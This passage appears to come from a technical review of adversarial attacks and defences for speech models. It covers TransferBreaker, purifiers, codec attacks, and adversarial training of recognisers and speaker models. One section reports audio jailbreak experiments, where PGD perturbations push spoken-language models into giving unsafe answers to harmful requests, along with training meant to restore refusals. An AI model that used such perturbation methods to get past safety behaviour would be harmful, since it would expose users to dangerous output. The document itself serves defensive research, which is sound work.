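In TransferBreaker, published in October 2026, Nafez and colleagues take the inner attack's gradients from a different model while still updating the weights of the one they want to protect. Standard adversarial fine-tuning attacks the firm's own model as it changes. Their simplest method attacks the frozen public model instead, and trains the firm's model on the result. With $L_b$ the loss of the public base model and $L_t$ the loss of the firm's target model, the two steps are:

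$$\delta_{\text{base}} = \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L_b(x+\delta, y), \qquad \min_{\theta_t} L_t(x+\delta_{\text{base}}, y)$$

They explain the difference with a linear approximation. For a small cap $\varepsilon$ on each sample, standard training minimises roughly the first expression below, and training on the base model's perturbations minimises the second:

$$L_t(x,y) + \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x L_t\|_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_t(x,y) + \varepsilon \, \big\langle \nabla_x L_t, \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L_b) \big\rangle$$

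The first penalises any steep slope in the target's loss, while the second penalises a slope only in the direction that an attacker with the public model would choose. For example, a recording might have two samples, with a target gradient of $(3, -3)$ and a base-model gradient that is positive for both. The base model's perturbation raises both samples, and their effects on the target's loss cancel, so the penalty is zero. But an attacker who knew the target's gradient would raise the first sample and lower the second, increasing the loss by $6\varepsilon$.

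This narrower goal is easier to reach. It could also save computation, because the public model never changes and a developer could in principle compute each recording's perturbation once and store it.

The full method adds two things. In about half of the training batches, the inner attack blends gradients from both models. At step $k$ of $K$ it follows

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{2K}\right)\frac{\nabla L_b}{\|\nabla L_b\|_1} + \frac{k}{2K}\,\frac{\nabla L_t}{\|\nabla L_t\|_1}$$

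so in a ten-step attack the target's share grows from 5% to 50%. The other addition is a penalty on the model's internal representation. If $h_t$ and $h_b$ are the encoder outputs of the target and base models, each with $d$ numbers, the total loss is

$$L_t(x,y) + 4\,L_t(x+\delta,y) + \frac{2.5}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The last term pulls the target's representation of an altered recording towards the public model's representation of the clean one.

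Nafez and colleagues tested the method in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic on two Whisper models, wav2vec2 and MMS, a recogniser that covers more than 1,000 languages. The averages over all twelve combinations were:

| Training | WER on clean speech | WER under attacks made on the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| Full TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

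The full method had the lowest WER under attack in every combination. It also beat standard adversarial training on clean speech in all but one, Polish on the larger Whisper model. Training for longer did not close the gap: doubling the epochs of standard training on Polish Whisper-Medium lowered its WER under attack only from 44.0% to 41.5%. Nor did the result depend on a weak test attack, since the strongest of seven alternatives raised the full method's WER on the same model from 24.2% to 26.0%. (The full method also lost less accuracy than plain fine-tuning under babble noise and phone compression.)

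The advantage shrinks when the attacker uses a different model from the one the defender trained against. Nafez and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the defence and applies it to the same public model with other data, in this case audiobooks. This produces a surrogate much closer to the firm's private model. They also tested an attacker with the private model itself. For Polish Whisper-Medium, the WERs were as follows, with a dash where they give no figure:

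| Model the attacker uses | Trained with base-model gradients only | Standard adversarial fine-tuning | Full TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public base model | 22.4% | 44.0% | 24.2% |
| Surrogate trained on other data | 57.6% | – | 44.1% |
| Surrogate trained on the firm's own data | – | – | 48.6% |
| The private model itself | 65.8% | 57.0% | 57.5% |

Base-model gradients alone gave the best protection against attacks from the public model and the worst against attacks from the private model, as the two-sample example suggests. Most of the improvement against the surrogate came from the blended gradients. Adding them to the simple method lowered WER from 57.6% to 45.8%, while adding only the penalty on representations lowered it to 56.6%.

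WER under surrogate attacks averaged 45.0% after standard adversarial training and 43.1% with the full method, across six combinations of model and language. Nafez and colleagues did not repeat their training runs, so the 1.9-point gap could be due to chance. The full method's 15-point advantage over standard training is much more convincing, but it applies to an attacker who uses the public model unmodified. A firm that expects a better-informed attacker still needs gradients from its own model, and even then the model may get more than 40% of words wrong.

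A defender who borrows gradients from another model also needs that model to be similar to their own. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, perturbations made using recognisers trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), such as wav2vec2, did not transfer to Whisper. Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to correct damaged audio, and its encoder processes up to 30 seconds at once. Training Whisper on perturbations from wav2vec2 would therefore probably give it examples that it already handles. The public model suits TransferBreaker because it has the same architecture and starting weights as the firm's model.

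### How much data and computing power

The main TransferBreaker experiments used about 30 hours of transcribed speech per language, but far less can be enough against attacks built with the public model. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-Medium on 2.5 hours of Finnish and 2.3 hours of Vietnamese, expanded fourfold with ordinary data augmentation. WER under attack fell from 96.3% to 26.0% in Finnish and from 94.3% to 34.6% in Vietnamese, while WER on clean speech rose by less than two points in each language. They did not report results for surrogate attacks in these languages.

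Some methods train on another model's output instead of transcripts. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) defends speech tokenizers, which turn audio into discrete units for other models to use. It trains the tokenizer to reconstruct clean audio and to match Whisper's internal representations. This requires no transcripts, but the defender must be able to change the tokenizer's weights. The add-on by Bai and colleagues also learns from a model's output, in this case the embedding of the clean recording, but they made the attacks using pairs of recordings labelled as coming from the same speaker or different speakers.

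A customer of a paid service can go further and train a replacement. In *MI-Fuse*, Huang, Lin and Lee (2025) used a large audio model that they could only query, as a customer would, to label the emotion in unlabelled recordings. They then trained their own smaller model on those labels, with a second classifier as an extra teacher, and it became more accurate than the large model on the new recordings. They were aiming for accuracy rather than robustness, but a customer who builds such a model has its weights and gradients and could train it adversarially. This would protect the replacement but not the original service.

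TransferBreaker takes about twelve times as long as plain fine-tuning and 1.8 times as long as standard adversarial training. On a single consumer graphics card, its four epochs on Whisper-Medium took 20.8 hours. Memory use peaked at 21.7 GB, which fits on a 24 GB card. The finished model runs no slower than before. Each batch uses either the base model's perturbation or the blended one, chosen at random. Using both for every batch nearly doubled the training time, to 40.5 hours, and lowered WER under attack by only 0.4 points.

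The resources that adversarial training needs are harder to supply for larger models. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) considered it impractical for large spoken-language models and added random noise to the input instead. An informed attacker could still defeat this defense with louder perturbations. A year later, however, Alexos and colleagues trained such models adversarially, using only 4 hours of harmful requests in the inner attack.

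### Defences that need less access

A defender without access to a model's gradients or weights can still change each recording before the model receives it. The simplest change is to add random noise, which can mask a carefully chosen perturbation. The defender can also compress and decompress the recording, which discards fine detail. Purification usually adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to recover clean audio from noisy audio. None of these methods requires access to the protected model, so even a customer of a paid service could use them.

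They can work very well against an attacker who doesn't know about them. Bai and colleagues compared several on ECAPA-TDNN, using a 50-step attack. The figures are equal error rates. AudioPure is a diffusion purifier trained only on clean audio.

| Defence | Clean speech | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
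| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Their trained add-on | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the added noise provides most of a diffusion purifier's protection, because removing the noise afterwards made little difference against the unaware attacker. But denoising seems to matter against informed attackers, since noise alone failed badly in the last column and AudioPure did much better. The denoising step may remove more of the perturbation, or it may only make the attacker's gradients less useful, in which case a better attack could eliminate the advantage.

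Results for codecs, the programs that compress and decompress audio, show how easily a test with a weak attack can mislead. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* reports that, with a cap of 0.001 and an unaware attacker, three neural codecs in front of Whisper cut WER from 38% to between 9% and 11%, while MP3 compression cut it only to 20%. In front of wav2vec2, MP3 did more harm than the attack, raising WER from 10% to 18%.

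An informed attacker needs gradients through the codec, which are hard to get because a neural codec replaces each piece of the signal with the nearest entry in a fixed list. A tiny change to the input usually leaves that choice the same, so the gradient is zero. A common workaround is to treat the codec as if it returned its input unchanged. When an attacker used this method with a cap of 0.005, Whisper's WER behind the codec was only about 7%. This should raise suspicion, because the informed attacker did less damage than the unaware one despite having five times the cap.

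A better attack replaces the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average of all of them. If $r$ is the piece of signal and $e_j$ are the entries, the weights are

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_{l} \exp(-\|r-e_l\|^2/\tau)}$$

The attack gradually lowers $\tau$, so the average approaches the codec's real choice while still giving useful gradients. It did much more damage than the workaround at strong and moderate compression. It also largely removed the advantage of moderate compression, which had looked like the best setting against an unaware attacker.

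For speech recognition, filters can also fall short when the attacker is unaware of them. Nafez and colleagues tested two filters in front of a Whisper-Medium model with ordinary fine-tuning, attacking it in Portuguese with perturbations made using the public model. WER was 62.5% with an ordinary speech denoiser and 54.4% with a diffusion purifier, compared with 21.7% for TransferBreaker. The purifier also raised WER on clean speech to 29.4%, about twice TransferBreaker's 15.1%. Because the purifier would run on every recording, users would get these extra errors even when no one was attacking.

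How much a filter reduces a model's accuracy depends on which features of the audio the model uses. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) considers synthetic-speech detectors, which are often impractical to retrain because they are fixed. A purifier that helps a speech recogniser identify words can also remove the faint traces that distinguish a synthetic voice from a real one. The paper proposes letting the detector guide how strongly the purifier treats each recording, which again requires some access to the detector's output.

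## Experiments on speech recognition and spoken-language models

In 2018, Sun and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on adversarial examples to help it cope with background noise and unfamiliar microphones, not to stop attackers, and they never attacked the finished model. Later experiments did attack the trained models, but nearly always with the kind of attack used in training.

### Adversarial examples as practice for noisy speech

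Sun and colleagues used Aurora-4, a set of read newspaper sentences with four test conditions. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise speech on 7,138 recordings, some with noise added. After each ordinary update, they made an adversarial batch with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), using a perturbation size of 0.3 in feature units, and updated the weights again. The figures are word error rates (WER).

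| Training | Clean | Noise | Different microphone | Both | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2% | 6.1% | 6.4% | 18.1% | 11.1% |
| With adversarial examples | 3.5% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Teacher-student | 2.9% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| Teacher-student with adversarial examples | 3.1% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 13.1% | 8.5% |
| Teacher-student with random changes | 3.6% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 14.9% | 9.5% |

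The paper's best-known result is a 23% relative reduction in errors from the first row to the fourth. Part of this reduction comes from teacher-student training, in which a model that receives the clean version of each recording guides one that receives the noisy version. Adversarial examples alone cut errors by 14%. The hardest condition makes up three-sevenths of the test recordings but accounts for about 84% of the overall improvement.

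In the control in the last row, Sun and colleagues replaced the sign of the gradient with a random one, keeping the size of the change the same. Most of the benefit disappeared, so the direction of the perturbation matters even when the goal is to handle ordinary noise. Adversarial training helped less on CHiME-4, a set of tablet recordings from buses, cafés and streets, where WER on real recordings fell from 30.6% to 28.8%.

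None of this shows that the recogniser would resist an attack. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, say that training with FGSM gives much less robustness than training with projected gradient descent (PGD). They add that few people had tried PGD on speech recognisers because strong attacks take much longer to compute there than on classifiers.

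### A first test under attack

Kürzinger and colleagues trained their models on more than 200 hours of TED talks and attacked them with the same single-step method that had produced the adversarial training examples. They set the perturbation size to 0.3 in the attacks and drew it at random between 0 and 0.3 during training, again in feature units. The figures below are WERs using both parts of the recogniser and no separate language model.

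| Model | Clean test set | Under attack | White noise at 30 dB | White noise at 5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 50 million parameters | 18.6% | 89.9% | 21.3% | 68.3% |
| Trained on perturbations from the decoder, 14 million | 16.9% | 56.8% | 18.9% | 65.0% |
| Trained on perturbations from both parts, 14 million | 16.5% | 58.6% | 18.7% | 65.8% |

The adversarially trained models were also much smaller than the baseline, so it is unclear how much of the apparent improvement on every measure came from the adversarial examples. Separating the two effects would require a 14-million-parameter model with ordinary training. The smaller network may have suited the data better, which would explain the modest gains on clean and noisy speech.

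The 33-point drop under attack is harder to explain that way, since WER in loud white noise fell by only about 3 points, so adversarial training probably did help. But the description doesn't make clear whether each model was attacked with perturbations made from its own gradients. If all three were attacked with perturbations made from the baseline's gradients, part of the drop would be due only to the attack transferring poorly to a smaller network.

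Even on the favourable reading, the model got more than half the words wrong after a single attack step. A longer attack could do more harm. When Joshi and colleagues raised the number of steps from 7 to 500, the WER of their adversarially trained recogniser rose from 40% to 69%.

### How much robustness comes without an inner attack

Many developers already add background noise to training data, which takes far less computation than running an attack in every batch. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, tested whether this also protects against attacks. They trained each of four recogniser designs in three ways on 100 hours of clean audiobooks: with no alterations, with the speed changed by up to 5%, and with speed changes, background noise and echo together.

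They then made 300 adversarial examples for each model with Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, using the model's own gradients and up to 3,000 steps. An attack succeeded only if the model transcribed the attacker's whole sentence without an error. After succeeding, the attack searches for a quieter perturbation that still works, so the loudness of the final perturbation is part of the result rather than a budget fixed in advance. Each cell below gives the figure for training without alterations, then for training with all of them.

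| Recogniser | WER on clean speech | WER on noisy speech | Successful attacks | Perturbation's level below the speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 3.1% → 3.0% | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 35.4 → 35.4 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence, 5,000 word pieces | 8.2% → 8.6% | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88.3% → 74.0% | 27.2 → 23.9 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence, 1,000 word pieces | 9.2% → 10.0% | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98.3% → 96.0% | 42.0 → 37.7 dB |
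| Transformer | 9.9% → 8.5% | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 56.3 → 54.9 dB |

The two sequence-to-sequence models improved the most in ordinary noise and also became somewhat harder to attack. Attacks on the first needed perturbations about 46% larger in amplitude but still succeeded three times in four. The other two models hardly changed. Resistance to attack varied much more between model designs than between training methods. Attacks on the transformer worked with perturbations about 29 dB quieter than those needed for the first sequence-to-sequence model.

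In one exception, training wav2vec with speed changes alone forced the attacker to use perturbations about twice as large, at 29.6 dB below the speech. But training with the full set of alterations, which includes the same speed changes, gave no such benefit. The exception therefore seems more likely to come from chance variation between training runs than from any protective effect of the speed changes.

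Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation should be a standard part of training. This is reasonable because augmentation takes little extra compute, but it would not stop an attacker with access to the model.

Noise can protect a recogniser considerably better if the defender adds it during use as well as in training. Olivier and Raj fine-tuned DeepSpeech2, an older recogniser, for one epoch on audiobooks with random noise. In use, their system adds noise of the same strength to 16 copies of each recording, transcribes them and chooses each word by vote. Their attacker knew about this defence and averaged gradients over 16 random draws of noise. The second column gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at which the attacker could make the system output a chosen sentence, so a lower figure means a louder attack.

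| Defence | SNR the attacker needed | WER without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 dB | 8% |
| Noise of 0.01, with training | 14 dB | 11% |
| Noise of 0.01, with a filter instead of training | 10 dB | 17% |
| Noise of 0.02, with training | 8 dB | 14% |
| Noise of 0.02, with a filter instead of training | 5 dB | 31% |

At 8 dB the perturbation is clearly audible, with about nine times the amplitude it has at 27 dB. But the versions without the training resisted slightly louder attacks than the trained ones. The protection therefore seems to come mainly from the noise added during use, while the training keeps the recogniser accurate enough to be useful. The tests covered 100 recordings and included no PGD-trained model.

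### Teaching a spoken-language model to refuse

The experiments by Alexos and colleagues concern harmful answers rather than wrong transcripts. Their two spoken-language models each joined a speech encoder to a FLAN-T5 language model, one with 800 million parameters and the other with 3 billion.

They could find no public recordings of people reading harmful requests, so they used two speech synthesisers to make 6,600 recordings for training, about 4 hours in total, and 66 for testing. Another synthesiser supplied up to 150 hours of harmless questions. The test attack was PGD with access to the whole model. It took 50 steps of 0.001 each and, as in training, had no cap on the total change. A separate language model then classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

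| Training | Safe answers out of 66, larger model | Safe answers out of 66, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 8 (12.1%) | 3 (4.5%) |
| Ordinary safety tuning | 32 (48.5%) | 5 (7.6%) |
| Adversarial, 25 hours of harmless speech | 12 (18.2%) | 17 (25.8%) |
| Adversarial, 50 hours of harmless speech | 40 (60.6%) | 22 (33.3%) |
| Adversarial, 150 hours of harmless speech | 47 (71.2%) | 13 (19.7%) |

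For the larger model, the best adversarial training gave 15 more safe answers than ordinary safety tuning. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 39 percentage points for the difference, so an advantage is likely but its size is very uncertain. The adversarially trained model also did better at each of the weaker step sizes that Alexos and colleagues tried. However, successful attacks on it needed an average of 19 steps, hardly more than the 17 needed after ordinary tuning.

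Without an attack, the larger model gave 39 safe answers before safety tuning, 64 after ordinary tuning and 66 after adversarial training. Ordinary tuning nearly solved the problem for unaltered requests, but the attack undid half of that improvement.

The amount of harmless speech made a surprisingly large difference. With only 25 hours, the larger model did much worse than after ordinary tuning. The smaller model did best with 50 hours and worse with 150, which Alexos and colleagues attributed to overfitting. The comparison between model sizes is slightly uneven because they trained the smaller model against 30 attack steps but tested both with 50.

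The comparison with ordinary tuning also does not isolate the effect of the inner attack. According to the paper, ordinary tuning consisted of 100 epochs on harmful requests, whereas adversarial training alternated between harmful requests and harmless questions, so some of the gain could come from the alternation. Training a model with the same alternation but with unaltered harmful requests would separate the two effects.

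The judge is another source of error. Alexos and colleagues had people label 100 answers, one person per answer, and found that the judge had flagged only 65% of the unsafe ones. If it missed 35% of unsafe answers in every condition and never flagged a safe one, the actual number of unsafe answers would be about 29 instead of 19 after adversarial training, and about 52 instead of 34 after ordinary tuning. Safe answers would fall to 37 and 14, so both models would be less safe than reported, but the gap between them would be wider.

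That correction cannot be right for every model, however. For the model without safety tuning, it raises the number of unsafe answers from 58 to 89, when there were only 66 answers in total. Either the judge misses more unsafe answers in some conditions than in others, or it sometimes flags safe ones. If it never flags safe answers, it would have to catch all the unsafe answers after ordinary tuning and only 56% of them after adversarial training for the advantage of adversarial training to disappear. This seems unlikely, but 100 labelled answers are too few to rule it out for each model separately.

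The language models are far smaller than those in current assistants, and before safety tuning the larger one gave unsafe answers to 27 of the 66 unaltered requests. Adversarial training might add less to a model that already refuses reliably, or it might work better in a model with more capacity. Two model sizes are too few to show a trend. The judge also rated the relevance of the answers, which was slightly higher after adversarial training (86%) than after ordinary tuning (83%). Alexos and colleagues do not report how often the trained model refused harmless questions, which is the most obvious risk of such training.

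Because adversarial training takes a lot of computation, other researchers have turned to defences that don't change the model's weights. The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes several, including one by Jin and colleagues that adds its own perturbation to selected frequency bands to trigger the model's safety behaviour.

### Why clean accuracy sometimes rises and sometimes falls

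Adversarial training usually made recognisers a little worse on clean speech. Nafez and colleagues found that the standard method raised WER on clean speech by between 0.3 and 6.6 points in all twelve combinations of model and language. Sun and colleagues also found a small increase on clean recordings, with and without a teacher.

The reports of improvement are less solid. The gain that Kürzinger and colleagues found may come from the smaller network. In *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the SpeechLM recogniser on 100 hours of audiobooks, perturbing its internal representation of speech sounds instead of the waveform. WER on clean audiobooks fell from 3.34% to 3.32%, or two fewer errors per 10,000 words, which is good evidence that the training did no harm but little evidence that it helped.

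The benefits of adversarial training are easier to find when the test speech differs from the training speech. Qi and colleagues averaged WER over eight other collections, including meetings, talks and noisy recordings. Their adversarial training alone lowered it from 36.5% to 35.2%. Ordinary alterations, such as noise and echo, lowered it to 34.2% without an inner attack and to 32.6% when used to guide the inner attack. Adversarial training that perturbs the waveform lowered it only to 36.2%, so where the perturbation enters the model seems to matter. Sun and colleagues likewise found that the hardest test condition improved the most, while the clean one got worse.

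A plausible explanation is that the inner attack finds changes to which the model is too sensitive, some of which noise or a new microphone can also produce. Training the model to ignore these changes then helps with unfamiliar speech. In clean speech, however, small details may carry useful information. Nafez and colleagues set the perturbation cap from the average power of the whole recording, so a perturbation may be at least as loud as a quiet consonant. The model then has to learn to rely less on that consonant.

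If so, a model that has to resist fewer perturbations should lose less accuracy, and Nafez and colleagues found that it does. Their simplest method, which uses only the public model's perturbations, gave a lower WER on clean speech than standard adversarial training in all nine combinations where they compared the two. For Polish Whisper-Medium, the WER was 9.6% with plain fine-tuning, 11.0% with the simplest method and 12.9% with standard adversarial training.

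The strength of the attack used in training may also matter. Kürzinger et al. and Qi et al. trained with single-step attacks and did not test their recognisers against multi-step ones. The recognisers that Joshi et al. and Nafez et al. trained and tested with multi-step attacks all lost some accuracy on clean speech. Joshi et al. fine-tuned an existing recogniser because, they write, adversarial training from scratch has trouble converging in speech recognition. None of these experiments showed that a recogniser could both withstand a multi-step attack and transcribe clean speech better than before.

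### When the test repeats the training attack

Alexos and colleagues trained and tested their larger model against attacks of the same size, 50 steps of 0.001, on requests from the same synthesisers. Such an attack can change each sample by at most 0.05. Raising the pitch of a tone by 1%, as in the earlier example, can change some samples by nearly three times as much. The 71.2% therefore doesn't measure how the model responds to a harmful request in a slightly higher voice, let alone an angry or hurried one.

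Two recognisers could do equally well against additive perturbations but rely on different cues. One might identify words from cues that survive both noise and changes of speed, while the other ignores faint noise but still relies on each sound lasting about as long as it did in the training data. Testing with more attack steps or more recordings might show that either is weaker than it seemed, but could not reveal this difference, because no recording in the test has a different rhythm or rate.

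Adversarial training can fail even against additive noise if the attack uses more noise than the training did. Joshi and colleagues trained a recogniser with noise caps of up to 0.02. At a cap of 0.1, it did no better than an undefended one, and both had a WER above 100%. Liao and colleagues instead tested adversarially trained recognisers against a different kind of attack, which rebuilds speech from altered features.

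*Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025) applies PGD training to the recognition of single spoken letters, and gives natural variation in speaking rate as one reason the recogniser should be robust. But faster speech generally lies outside the inner attack's budget, so PGD training doesn't expose the recogniser to it and shouldn't be expected to protect against it.

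## Experiments on speaker recognition

Researchers have tested adversarially trained speaker models against a wider range of attacks than they have used on speech recognisers, so these tests better show what happens when the test attack differs from the training attack. Most of the evidence comes from four studies published between 2020 and 2022. In each, the model identifies which of a fixed group of people is speaking, having been trained on their voices, and the attacker has white-box access unless stated otherwise.

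### The first broad comparison

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) used 100 hours of audiobook recordings by 251 people to train and test a small convolutional network with about 219,000 weights. They trained it on 90% of each person's recordings, and it named the right speaker 94% of the time on the rest. A 100-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack with a perturbation cap of 0.002 reduced its accuracy to 0%.

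The perturbations in that test had a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 30 dB. Jati and colleagues report that accuracy also fell to 0% at 40 dB, which is consistent with the smallest cap they tried, 0.0005. At that cap, the altered recordings still scored above 4 out of 4.5 on an automatic measure of speech quality.

They then compared three defences, all at a cap of 0.002: adversarial training with the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), adversarial training with ten-step PGD, and Lipschitz regularisation, which penalises a model when a small change to the recording causes a large change in its output. The figures are accuracies averaged over ten runs. The attack in the fourth column, from Carlini and Wagner, uses the margin loss, which favours the most similar wrong speaker.

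| Training | Clean speech | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner, capped | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| FGSM | 82% | 20% | 9% | 0% |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 96% | 44% | 10% | 0% |
| Ten-step PGD | 92% | 73% | 58% | 43% |

PGD training was the only defence that gave any protection against the PGD attack. FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and did slightly worse than no defence even under FGSM. Adding random noise of the same size to the training data lowered accuracy under FGSM from 25% to 17% and left it at 0% under PGD.

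Jati and colleagues used only ten attack steps in training because more would have taken too much computation. Ten seems to have been enough against the same kind of attack, since raising the number of test steps from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy only from about 48% to 43%. They suggest that the perturbation already reaches its maximum allowed size within 20 to 30 steps, so further steps add little.

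### Combining three losses in one inner attack

Pal and colleagues, from the same laboratory, kept the data, the network design and the cap, and tried to improve the inner attack. Their hybrid adversarial training adds feature scattering and the margin loss to the cross-entropy loss that the inner attack usually raises:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{CE}} + L_{\text{FS}} + L_{\text{M}}$$

The method makes one perturbation per recording rather than running three attacks and pooling the results. Each of the ten steps follows the gradient of the whole sum.

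Feature scattering first measures how different the model's output for each clean recording $x_i$ in a batch is from its output for each perturbed recording $x_j+\delta_j$, using the cosine of the angle between the two outputs. It then finds the cheapest way to match the clean set to the perturbed set:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(f(x_i),\, f(x_j+\delta_j)\big), \qquad L_{\text{FS}} = \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, C_{ij}$$

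Here $T_{ij}$ is the share of clean recording $i$ that the matching assigns to perturbed recording $j$. Raising this cost moves the perturbed outputs away from all the clean ones, without targeting any particular wrong speaker. Pal and colleagues hoped that combining the three aims would produce more varied perturbations and expose more of the model's weaknesses.

The table gives accuracies at a cap of 0.002. The Carlini-Wagner attack here also keeps to that cap.

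| Training | Clean speech | FGSM | 40-step PGD | 40-step Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD | 97.3% | 88.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Feature scattering alone | 96.1% | 82.9% | 53.2% | 32.5% |
| Hybrid | 97.7% | 90.1% | 78.8% | 78.5% |

The hybrid method beat plain PGD training by about 3 points under both strong attacks and was slightly better on clean speech. With roughly 2,900 test recordings, the choice of recordings is unlikely to explain a 3-point gap. However, Pal and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, and results could differ by a point or two between runs.

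The details of ordinary PGD training seem to matter far more than the extra losses. With the same network design, data, perturbation cap and number of inner steps, Jati and colleagues got 43% accuracy under PGD attack and Pal and colleagues got about 75%. Jati and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, while Pal and colleagues trained for 200 with a different optimiser and lowered the learning rate twice. Chen and colleagues later trained a very similar network for 300 epochs and got 54%, so training length can't be the whole explanation. A new defence that beats a published baseline by a few points may therefore owe its lead to better-tuned training, unless the researchers retrained the baseline themselves, as Pal and colleagues did.

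PGD training also protected against adversarial examples made on a surrogate model. Jati and colleagues found that examples made on a larger undefended network cut the small undefended network's accuracy from 98% to 8%. When Pal and colleagues tested the PGD-trained model on examples made on an undefended one, its accuracy stayed at 97.3%, the same as on clean speech. Examples made on a model trained with feature scattering lowered it only to 96.5%. These tests did not include a surrogate trained the same way as the target, which a well-informed attacker would probably use.

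### Raising the perturbation cap

A cap of 0.002 allows only faint noise, so a defender might want to train with a larger one. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) tested the downsides of doing so in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. They fine-tuned a larger network, pre-trained on more than 6,000 speakers, to tell 40 people apart. They then trained it adversarially with ten-step PGD at several caps. They tested it against the basic iterative method, which is equivalent to PGD with a cap per sample.

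| Cap in training | Clean speech | Attack at 0.001 | Attack at 0.01 | Attack at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 98.8% | 55.9% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 97.2% | 90.3% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 70.9% | 66.9% | 39.2% | 8.3% |
| Random, up to 0.01 | 75.5% | 72.7% | 39.4% | 8.9% |

Training with adversarial noise capped at 0.001 protected the model well against noise up to that size and lowered its accuracy on clean speech by less than 3 points. Against noise ten times larger, the same model was right only one time in five. Training with a cap of 0.01 doubled that accuracy, but the model then misidentified 29% of clean recordings, three times the error rate of the 0.001 model under an attack at 0.001. Drawing a new cap at random for each update recovered about 5 points of accuracy on clean speech without reducing robustness. PGD training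 did not converge with caps above 0.01.

These attacks appear to have used only seven steps, so a longer attack might lower the figures further.

FGSM training converged at a cap of 0.1, but the model named the right speaker in only 46% of clean recordings, compared with 96% of recordings under an FGSM attack of that size. Joshi and colleagues call this overfitting to the attack, though label leaking would produce the same pattern.

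The results suggest that a defender would struggle to protect against bigger changes just by raising the cap $\varepsilon$. For speech at a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 0.05, a cap of 0.01 allows only noise at least 14 dB below the speech, and raising the cap that far removed more than a quarter of the model's clean accuracy. A model with more capacity, or one trained adversarially from the start, might tolerate a larger cap.

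### Why the attack has to be adapted to the defence

Joshi and colleagues proposed processing each recording before the speaker model receives it, which at first appeared to work much better than adversarial training. One version used a vocoder to rebuild the waveform from its spectrogram. At a cap of 0.01, accuracy was 99.5% when the attacker could only approximate the vocoder's gradients, but 0.8% with the same defence when the attacker computed them exactly.

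Defences that use randomness cause a different problem for the attacker, because a gradient computed with one draw of noise may be of little use when the system draws different noise. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a model to cope with loud random noise, then added such noise to each recording, and kept 97.7% accuracy at the same cap. Chen and colleagues object that this test did not properly account for the randomness. In their own experiments, random noise became ineffective once the attacker averaged over many draws. They used much quieter noise, though, so it is unclear how far the 97.7% would fall.

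Chen and colleagues proposed a random defence called feature compression and combined it with adversarial training. The system splits a recording into short frames, each described by a list of acoustic features. An algorithm called k-means groups similar frames into clusters, one for every five frames, and the system replaces each cluster with its average. This blurs small changes to individual frames. K-means starts from randomly chosen frames, and this choice can affect the result. For example, if the system reduces three frames with the values 0, 2 and 4 to two, starting from the first two frames gives 0 and 3, while starting from the last two gives 1 and 4.

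An attacker who ignores the compression optimises the perturbation for features that the model never receives. An attacker who includes it but runs it only once prepares for one outcome, when the system may produce another. Chen and colleagues therefore had the attacker raise the average loss over $R$ random runs, where $g_r$ is the compression in run $r$:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} L\big(\theta,\, g_r(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

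Researchers call this expectation over transformation. Olivier and Raj's attacker did much the same with 16 draws of noise. Chen and colleagues began with 50 runs per step and increased the number until the attack stopped improving, at 275. They also searched for the best step size. All the attacks below use 100 steps and a cap of 0.002.

| Model | Clean speech | First adapted attack | Strongest attack found |
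|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.1% | 0% | – |
| PGD training | 95.7% | 53.8% | 47.0% |
| PGD training with feature compression | 97.8% | 85.5% | 60.6% |

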